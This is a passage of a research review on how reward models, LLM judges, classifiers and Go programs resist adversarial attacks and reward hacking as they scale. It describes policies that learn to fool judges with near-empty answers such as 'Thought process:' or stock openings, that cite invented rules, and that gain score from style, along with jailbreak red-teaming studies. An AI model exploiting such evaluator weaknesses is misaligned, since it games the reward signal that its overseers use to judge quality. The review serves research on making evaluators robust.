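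For their main study, Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3B reward models with several kinds of adversarial training. Without adversarial training, simple edits succeeded 93% of the time and gradient-guided replacements 95%. A combination of four methods lowered these rates to 63% and 65%, and nearly tripled the average number of steps. Plausible replacements still succeeded 97% of the time, but took 83 steps instead of 49. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%.

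Training against one kind of attack often did not protect against another. Training on gradient-guided replacements is close to standard practice for language models, but it reduced the success rate of inserted sentences only from 2.3% to 2.0%. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack and also helped somewhat against edits.

More preference data may also protect a reward model. Skywork's 3B model had no known adversarial training, yet it resisted simple edits slightly better than the 3B model that Tamber and colleagues trained with the combined method. Skywork used 26 million preference pairs, while Tamber and colleagues used much smaller public datasets. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in other ways.

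*Reward Under Attack* (2026) suggests that evaluators can also differ in whether an attack transfers to new problems. It attacked process reward models by adding strings to solutions of eight competition maths problems, then tested the same strings on eight new problems. The strings raised a 7B Qwen model's scores on the original problems but not on the new ones. An attacker would have to search again for each problem, which takes far more effort than reusing one string. The study also included a 1.5B Skywork model, but the two models come from different families, so the study does not show that size causes such differences.

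### Does resisting attacks help in training?

Attacks matter to someone training a policy only if the policy can find the same weaknesses. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training 8B policies against 8B reward models, some of which had been adversarially trained. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers. Policies trained against the more robust reward models won about 46% of comparisons and lost 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. They also tended to stay closer to the starting policy in KL distance.

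The advantage is small, and a model decided the winners, so the gold standard may contain errors. But the result supports the view that deliberate attacks and ordinary training exploit some of the same weaknesses.

The experiment also bears on Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal loss are equally robust. The 8B reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a slightly higher loss on ordinary comparisons than the one trained without it (0.158 against 0.157), yet it trained a better policy. Gao and colleagues were considering reward models that differ in size and data, so this result doesn't refute their hypothesis, but it shows that a developer can improve a reward model without lowering its loss on ordinary comparisons.

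### Fixed tests built from known tricks

An easier method is to collect answers that use known tricks and check whether reward models prefer them to honest ones. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this with RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers helped write good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to contain a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The general questions came from an existing benchmark.

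Unlike an attack, this test does not adapt to the evaluator. It also does not distinguish lack of robustness from lack of skill, because it includes no earlier, correct verdict that the trick could change.

The researchers tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest score, rating the good answer higher in 67.5% of pairs. The largest, at 20B, scored 79.9%, below a 3B model (82.8%) and an 8B model (84.1%) from another developer. A different 8B model scored only 71.8%, more than 12 points below the first 8B model.

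The two InternLM2 models give the fairest size comparison because they come from the same family. The table shows how often each preferred the good answer.

| Flaw in the other answer | 1.8B | 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or unsupported authority | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| Broken reasoning | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| Too much agreement, or missing caveats | 63.3% | 82.9% |
| Answers a different question | 52.2% | 66.8% |
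| Polished style that hides errors | 79.3% | 88.1% |
| All pairs | 70.0% | 79.9% |

The larger model made about a third fewer errors overall and did better in every category except answers with fake or unsupported authority. There it made 32 errors out of 198, compared with 20 for the smaller model. In the online shop, a reply of this kind might refuse a refund by citing a consumer law that does not exist. A policy could learn to produce such replies, much as the policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge learned to cite invented rules. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, but a developer who looked only at the average would miss this weakness.

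### What attacks on chat models can tell us

In much of the research on size and attacks, an attacker tries to persuade a chat model to give harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early large study by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, collected 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.

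Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The three other types showed no clear trend with size: a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one that used rejection sampling, a kind of best-of-N selection by a preference model.

Rejection sampling is the most relevant method here because it relies on an evaluator. But the flat trend describes the whole system, and a harmful answer could mean either that the preference model ranked the drafts badly or that the chat model produced no good ones. Three sizes are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

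*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The attackers used conversational methods like those of human red-teamers and had up to 25 attempts per harmful request. The study measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to attack. Panfilov and colleagues converted the scores to log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)) for a score of q, and found that for a given target, the log-odds of a successful attack rose roughly linearly with the capability gap between attacker and target. The success rate therefore follows an S-shaped curve. It stays high while the attacker is more capable than the target and drops quickly once the target overtakes the attacker.

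Twenty-five attempts by a weak model are therefore not the same effort as 25 by a strong one, so a test with a fixed attacker can make each new generation of targets look safer even if attackers are improving too. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics, which suggests that persuasion plays a large part.

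These results apply most directly to judges that read an answer and respond to its arguments, because a policy could try to persuade such a judge in much the same way. They apply less directly to reward models and classifiers, which return only a number or a label and have mostly been attacked by altering the text bit by bit.

An attack on a chat model succeeds only if the model is capable enough to write the harmful answer, so a weak chat model can appear safe because it is incompetent. An evaluator doesn't need that skill to give a wrong verdict. A chat model can also refuse a suspicious request, whereas most evaluators must return a verdict on whatever they receive.

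Safety training complicates the comparison further. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and larger models may learn more from each example, as they did in adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest this is why larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack, even though larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were not consistently more robust. Panfilov and colleagues found that four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their capability, which they attribute to heavy safety tuning.

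More capable chat models tend to resist persuasion better, but evaluators often lack equivalent training against people who dispute their verdicts. This may be why the larger moderators in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* gave way to rebuttals so often.

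## What image classifiers show about the errors that remain at scale

If an attacker edits a bad answer until a reward model prefers it, the edits may have made the answer better, so the model's new verdict may be correct. Images allow a cleaner test because researchers can set a numerical limit on how much an attack changes a picture, then show people the altered picture to check whether the correct label has changed. Image classifiers label photographs rather than judge another model's answers, but researchers have spent longer studying how their robustness grows with size.

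### The standard test

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. In the usual threat model (the rules for what an attacker may do), the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change every number by up to 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%.

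Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. It equals clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers usually run AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, and count the images on which all four fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist.

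Ordinary training provides almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In RobustBench's public ranking, a standard network has an accuracy of 94.78% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. The evidence on size therefore comes from networks that were trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training.

### Size, data and compute

In an early study, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found that greater size improves robustness more than ordinary accuracy. They measured robust accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, allowing changes of up to 16/255 to each pixel. Going from 152 layers to 338 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, but raised the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only 0.5 points. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers. Removing the unaltered images from the training data had a larger effect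 than adding layers, raising a 152-layer network's robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different sizes, amounts of data and training methods. They took the best result at each level of compute and fitted

robust accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01.

With an exponent that small, ten times the compute would raise a model from 60% to only about 61.4%. Size mattered more when the training data included a million synthetic images. The team's best model reached 60.14%, and a run that copied an earlier team's recipe fell more than 3 points short of the published result, so the fitted curve may understate what a given amount of compute can achieve.

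Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of size and data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their fitted law is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last one never does. A second fit converts loss to accuracy:

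robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

At a loss of 0.48, robust accuracy is about 90%, which is the predicted ceiling. The table shows what the two formulas imply for other cases.

| Parameters | Training images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 74% |
| 3.16 billion | 100 million | 76% |
| 316 million | 1 billion | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100 million | 79% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 90% |

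Without more data, even an infinitely large network would gain less than 5 points. Lower-quality images also reduce the ceiling. With images from one of the team's better generators, the constant term rises to 0.56, which puts the ceiling at about 84%.

The team's results support the advice to add data as well as parameters. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder for the same architecture, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of compute. The team's best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, reached 73.71%.

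Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance of about 90% would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. This is a long extrapolation, since none of their networks came near 90%. A curve that rises very slowly without a ceiling, like the one Debenedetti and colleagues fitted, might describe the same range about as well.

### Results since 2024

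The CIFAR-10 record has barely changed, and the 73.71% model still topped RobustBench's ranking in April 2026. A modified version of it scored 75.28% against AutoAttack but only 73.10% against a stronger attack, so the apparent improvement came from a weakness in the test. RobustBench's top model on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, dates from 2023 and scores 42.66%.

Progress has been faster on larger images, where developers have used far more data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points by training a very large network on DataComp-1B, a large collection of captioned images from the web. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection to train a robust version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. With changes of up to 4/255, it labelled 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly,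 compared with 42.5% for the best earlier robust version and 0% for the original. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, close to the original's 76.6%. The new model was larger than the earlier versions and was trained adversarially from the start, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Robust models usually lose more clean accuracy than that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5%. Part of the difference comes from architecture, but robust CIFAR-10 models were still on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The text classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained mostly avoided this loss.

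### Showing the pictures to people

The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. It misclassified about 632 of these even without the attack, since its clean accuracy was 93.68%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 attacked images and marked each answer as low or high confidence. The three people then labelled the original images.

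On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, roughly 25 points below their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If the people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%.

The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, which the team calls deceptive, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The others were ambiguous, with no clear object.

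| What the attacked picture shows | Pictures | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Its labelled class, recognisably | 1,902 | 72% |
| Apparently a different class | about 284 | 11% |
| No clear object | about 443 | 17% |

Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human result is very close to the 90% ceiling in their scaling law. They take this as evidence that the ceiling comes from invalid pictures and not from a flaw in the law. The match could be partly coincidence, because the ceiling is extrapolated from many networks, while the human result depends on pictures made to fool one of them. The human result also doesn't measure human robustness, because nobody designed the attacks to fool people. The labellers were few and knew the project. They also misread roughly one in ten of the original pictures, so the attack didn't cause all of the confusion.

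### Subtle errors and outdated labels

Whether a classifier is wrong about the deceptive pictures depends on its task. Suppose an attack changes a photograph of a horse so that everyone takes it for a dog. If the task is to identify the animal that was photographed, "dog" is a subtle error, because a person checking the answer would agree with it. If the task is to identify what the picture now shows, "dog" is correct and the original label no longer applies.

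The right reading depends on how the verdict will be used. A security camera needs to identify what is really there, even if someone has tampered with the image, while a filter that decides whether a picture is suitable for children needs to judge what viewers will see. The ambiguous pictures fit neither reading well. None of the ten classes is clearly right, so a good evaluator would report uncertainty, but the benchmark doesn't allow that answer.

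Neither reading accounts for most of the errors. When the team removed all 727 invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, while estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The remaining 17-point gap comes from pictures that people can still recognise.

However, the invalid share should grow as classifiers improve. If the same 727 pictures stayed invalid while the network learned to label others correctly, they would make up half of its errors at about 85% robust accuracy. Attacks on more robust networks may also produce more invalid pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks fooled people more easily when researchers had made the target network robust. Faint noise can fool a fragile network, but fooling a robust one may require changing the features that people also use.

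*Double Visual Defense* reports a similar result for a robust model it introduces, which answers questions about pictures. Attacks that could change pixels in any way within the limit began to produce misleading words in the image. A person could notice those words, so a more meaningful attack is not always harder to detect.

### Errors outside the pixel limit

Robust accuracy counts only errors close to a real photograph. Salvatore and colleagues looked at the rest of the space of possible pictures. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They then measured how varied the resulting pictures were with

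dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²),

where each λ is the variance of the pictures along one independent direction. The result is 1 if the pictures vary in a single direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all of them.

The dimension was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the pictures that a standard network confidently assigned to a class. Across 18 networks, the dimension of these accepted pictures fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Most of the pictures those networks accepted still looked like noise to people. Only a few, from the classes with the lowest dimensions, were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer.

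These errors are obvious, since a person would reject the noise immediately. A classifier can therefore make mostly subtle errors on images close to real photographs and a vast number of obvious ones elsewhere. A test that uses only images close to real photographs will reveal only the first kind, but an attacker who can submit any picture can use both.

The pixel limit also excludes large changes that leave the label correct, such as coloring a horse purple. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes attacks that shift a picture's hue and saturation but preserve its brightness, which can push accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%.

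### What carries over to text

Text has no agreed equivalent of the pixel limit. In the online shop, the one-word change from "You cannot return these shoes" to "You can return these shoes" makes a correct reply wrong, while a complete rewrite might leave the correct verdict unchanged. The number of edited words is therefore a poor guide to whether the original verdict still holds.

Researchers can deal with this by having people judge the attacked text again. The corrected rate is

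genuine success rate = measured success rate × share of successful attacks after which the original verdict is still right.

Suppose an attack overturns 90% of an evaluator's verdicts, but the original verdict is still right for the altered input in only 70% of those cases. The attack's true success rate is then 63%. This correction should be small for the gibberish that Howe and colleagues added to spam emails. It could be larger for the plausible word replacements that Tamber and colleagues used on reward models, because new words can change what an answer claims.

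The correction matters most when comparing evaluators of different sizes. If a larger evaluator resists meaningless edits, a larger share of the successful attacks on it may have changed the answer's quality. The measured attack success rate would then overstate the larger evaluator's remaining errors more than a smaller one's.

A policy in training writes new answers instead of altering labelled ones, so its answers have no old label that could go out of date. The closest parallel to a deceptive picture is an answer that fools both the evaluator and the gold standard, as the invented rules did with gpt-oss-120b. Text can also mislead human reviewers.

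The numbers from image classifiers do not apply to other learned evaluators. The 90% ceiling is specific to one dataset and one pixel limit, and size has had uneven effects on text classifiers. Howe and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not a full solution, but they limit that conclusion to computer vision.

The risk of outdated labels in adversarial training seems likely to carry over to evaluators of text. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training picture of a horse that was still labeled "horse" after an attack had made it look like something between a horse and a dog. A developer who automatically generates attacks on text could make the same mistake on a large scale, and an evaluator with enough capacity to fit every label would learn the wrong ones too.

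## Judging how severe the remaining errors are

Error counts and attack success rates do not measure how much harm each error does. That harm depends on how much each use of an exploit lowers true quality, how many prompts the exploit works on, and how stable it is.

Suppose the online shop's evaluator overrates two kinds of reply. Gushing apologies work on 60% of customers' messages and make each reply half a point worse on a 10-point scale. Promises of refunds that the shop does not owe work on 5% of messages and make each reply 8 points worse. If the assistant uses each exploit wherever it works,

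average loss = share of prompts on which the exploit works × quality lost per use.

The apologies cost 0.3 points per message on average and the refunds 0.4, so the error that affects far fewer customers does more damage.

A stable exploit keeps working after small changes to its wording or after the developer retrains the evaluator. If many similar wordings work, a policy is more likely to find one of them. If the exploit comes back in a new form after retraining, the developer can't remove it just by correcting the known cases.

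### Empty answers that large judges accept

Large judges can still make obvious errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many fail to reject an empty answer. The task was unusually easy, because each judge saw a question, a response and the correct answer, and only had to say whether the two answers matched.

The team noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. A 7B policy was being trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought process:". Qwen2.5-72B marked about 90% of the responses correct. This is a very severe error, because the responses were worthless and the judge accepted the same phrase on nearly every question.

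The team then tested other judges with ten empty responses on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The rest were stock openings such as "Solution", some in other languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses, on average and for the combination of response and question set it accepted most often. It also shows each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of real answers that people have checked.

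| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.05% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.30% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.95% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.50% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.15% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.00% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.70% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

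From 7B to 72B, Qwen's error rate on real answers nearly halved, but it accepted empty answers five times as often. A developer who compared the two models on VerifyBench alone would have picked the 72B model, which a policy could fool by answering with just a colon. The 72B model scored slightly lower than the 7B model on a harder version of the benchmark (78.3% against 80.2%), which was a weak sign of the problem.

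Acceptance of empty responses did not change steadily with size across the Qwen models. The 0.5B model accepted the fewest, but it was also a very poor judge, with 55% accuracy on VerifyBench. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. Testing only two sizes could therefore suggest either that larger models make this error less often (3B and 14B) or that they make it more often (14B and 72B).

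Size is clearly not the whole explanation. The two Llama models were about equally bad, and GPT-4o and Claude 4 were about as accurate as the 72B Qwen model but accepted only about a fifth as many empty responses.

### Why a more accurate judge might accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes judge answers in different ways. The 0.5B model may compare the texts literally, so it rejects anything that looks different, including many correct answers. The 1.5B and 3B models may detect loose similarities in meaning but not be able to check the details, so they accept too much. The 7B and 14B models can compare the texts properly. The largest models may solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the correct answer. If their solution is right, the two match, and the judge accepts the policy's answer whatever it is.

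The failure that the team describes differs from the safeguard that Zhou tested, in which a judge commits to its own answer and then compares it with the policy's. In the failure, the judge leaves the policy's answer out of the comparison.

To test the idea, the team removed the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. The rate at which the 72B model accepted empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on school maths problems and from 54.0% to zero on competition maths. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Solving the problem independently cannot explain the errors that remained, so the large model must have at least one other weakness.

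The team also asked judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. On school maths, this raised the 72B model's acceptance rate to 95.5% and the 7B model's from 12.8% to 87.6%. On competition problems, which a 7B model of that generation could rarely solve, the 7B model's rate stayed at about 4%. These results are roughly what we would expect if a judge that reasons step by step accepts an empty response whenever the judge itself solves the problem correctly.

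Reasoning helped the 72B model on questions from a mixture of school and university subjects, where its acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. Across all five sets, reasoning lowered the 72B model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Reasoning made judges more accurate on RewardBench, but it doesn't reliably remove crude errors.

### A severe error that was cheap to fix

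Training almost eliminated the problem. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong. A 7B Qwen model trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and a 32B model accepted 0.8%. The training data included none of the ten test responses. Accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.45% for the 7B model and 95.15% for the 32B model, so neither had learned to reject everything.

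The 20,000 extra examples don't account for all of the improvement. Another team trained the same 7B model on only the original 160,000 answers, and that judge accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses. The extra examples helped most in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The exploit was fairly stable under changes of wording, though some small changes made it much less effective. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of school maths problems and "Solution:" on 36.6%, but "The solution" on only 7.6%. The team searched a large collection of sentences for ones similar in meaning and found new phrases that also worked, including "Let's do this step by step", which succeeded half the time.

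These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the fault is easy to fix, so newer judges may not have it. A developer can check any judge in a few minutes by giving it blank responses. Comparisons of evaluator sizes should include the same test, because accuracy on real answers is a poor predictor of how a judge scores blank ones.

### Go programs that misread simple positions

Even programs that play the board game Go far better than any person make errors that an amateur can see, so the judges' limited capability may not fully explain their errors.

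The learned evaluator in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, is a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a position. A search uses these estimates to choose the next move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the compute spent on training KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which the team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

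The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

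The error is severe because the adversary can exploit it in nearly every game, and KataGo loses the whole game as a result. Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the trick to beat several more. KataGo's losses fell only slowly as it searched more. With 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of games.

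Attempts to remove the weakness also failed. KataGo's developer added similar positions to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three defences. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each defended program when the program used 65,536 steps of search per move.

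| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions collected from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

All three winning adversaries used variations on the same trick. The program retrained over nine rounds rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, so it had learned to resist each attack it met without learning the general lesson that a ring of stones can be captured. The variations look much alike to people and are equally easy for them to answer.

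The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program, beat the retrained program in 81% of games at 512 steps of search but only 4% at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues think a program could become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

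Neither study varied the size of the network, so the evidence concerns skill more than size. One result suggests that an evaluator's weaknesses change as it improves. The adversary that beat the newest KataGo network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Go programs learn mainly by playing themselves, which Tseng and colleagues suspect is why so many share the weakness. Evaluators that learn from labelled answers may have different weaknesses.

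Players had used KataGo for about three years before this research, apparently without anyone exploiting the error. An error that is obvious to anyone who sees it can stay hidden because ordinary use never produces the positions that reveal it.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

The preference models in WorldPM became better at rejecting planted flaws as they were scaled up, so larger evaluators do avoid some errors that smaller ones make. If the errors they avoid are mostly minor, the average severity of the remaining errors will rise.

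Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, found a similar pattern in models that solve problems. These models are not evaluators, so the result is only suggestive. The team made small changes to school maths problems and measured how often a change turned a model's right answer wrong or its wrong answer right. The table shows these rates for three sizes of Llama 3.1, each as a percentage of about 100 problems.

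| Change to the problem | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of 13 kinds of change | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The differences between 70B and 405B mean little with so few problems. The contrast between spelling and negation is much larger. The bigger models almost stopped failing on spelling mistakes, but they still failed on nearly a fifth of the problems in which a word such as "not" changed the meaning. Negation accounted for about 16% of all failures at 8B and 25% at 405B.

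A missing "not" in the shop's reply can promise a refund that the shop does not owe, which is worse than a misspelling that leaves the reply correct. If evaluators follow the same pattern, a larger one's errors will be worse on average. The total damage could still fall, because failures on negation declined slightly and most other failures declined a lot.

Some of the difficulty with negation may be specific to well-known problems, where Otmakhova and colleagues think the models often recalled the answer to the original version. An evaluator reading a newly written reply has no such answer to recall. Negation also caused fewer failures in two reasoning models on the same problems, 7% for GPT-5 and 9% for DeepSeek R1. But on an instruction-following test, both failed on 23% of the negated prompts, about as often as models without extended reasoning.

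### When rare overestimates are large enough

An evaluator can also overrate a few replies so heavily that they dominate a policy's average score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can completely fail to stop a policy from exploiting such errors.

They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the evaluator's error. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

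e^(kt) × P(X > t) → ∞ as t grows, for every k > 0.

If errors make the score heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL distance above zero, however small, some policy reaches that score within that distance. To construct one, pick a large error size t and let q be the starting policy's chance of writing a reply overrated by more than t. Then raise that chance to 1/t. The average score rises by roughly 1 point or more, because 1/t of the replies each gain at least t points. The KL distance is

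(1/t) × log((1/t)/q) + (1 − 1/t) × log((1 − 1/t)/(1 − q)).

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with a light one, where q = e^(−t).

| Size of error exploited (t) | Replies that exploit it | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the policy can gain its extra point of score with an ever smaller KL distance by exploiting rarer and larger errors. With a light tail, larger errors are so rare that exploiting them takes a larger KL distance. In the last row, 999 replies in 1,000 are as good as before, so the higher score reflects no true improvement. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the policy has hardly changed.

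The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues expect that training would more often raise both the score and the KL distance, with an uncertain effect on quality. Limiting the score also rules out the heavy-tailed case, since a judge that scores from 0 to 9 cannot overrate a reply by 1,000 points. But a limit doesn't reduce the number of prompts an exploit works on. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the 72B judge could answer only yes or no and the training included a KL penalty, yet the policy still learned to write nothing of value.

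### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings were also light-tailed.

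Because random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, the team also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a KL distance of about 13 from the chat model. Simply selecting high-scoring replies would gain far more at that distance.

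This is mildly reassuring, although a stronger search might have found worse errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports gibberish that a top-ranked 8B reward model scored above GPT-5's answers, even though the model scored random tokens poorly. The two models that Kwa and colleagues measured also come from different families, so their results do not show whether larger reward models have lighter tails.

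Even light-tailed errors can undo the gains from optimisation if they depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that optimisation can keep improving true quality if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. In their example without independence, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors are normally distributed, with twice the spread of quality. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, because excellent answers are even rarer. As optimisation pushes scores higher, the average quality of the policy's answers falls back to where it started.

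The researchers think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though open reward models appear to have light tails. OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, a developer who wants to grade severity needs to know which answers an evaluator overrates and by how much.

### How far an exploit spreads and how stable it is

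*Reward Under Attack* measures both spread and stability in process reward models. It tests attacks with added strings on the 7B Qwen model and on two Skywork models of different sizes, which allows a comparison within one family. The figures below are for strings of 100 tokens.

To measure stability, they changed each string slightly in many ways and calculated the volume under the resulting surface of scores, which they call the basin volume. A larger volume means scores stay high over a wider range of changes. They did the same with random strings for comparison.

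| | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on new problems without the string | 0.305 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| Score on new problems with the string | 0.924 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| Basin volume around the optimised string | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.57 |
| Basin volume around a random string | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

One string tripled the 1.5B Skywork model's scores on problems the string had not been optimised for, but barely affected the 7B model's scores. The 7B model's basin was also smaller. Both results fit what the optimistic view of size predicts, but they come from one model of each size and a handful of problems.

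The Qwen model had the largest basin of the three, but its string did not carry over to new problems, so a stable exploit is not necessarily a general one.

The researchers also trained a 1.5B policy against two of the process reward models. When they trained it against the 1.5B Skywork model, the policy's score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, they had the policy's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%.

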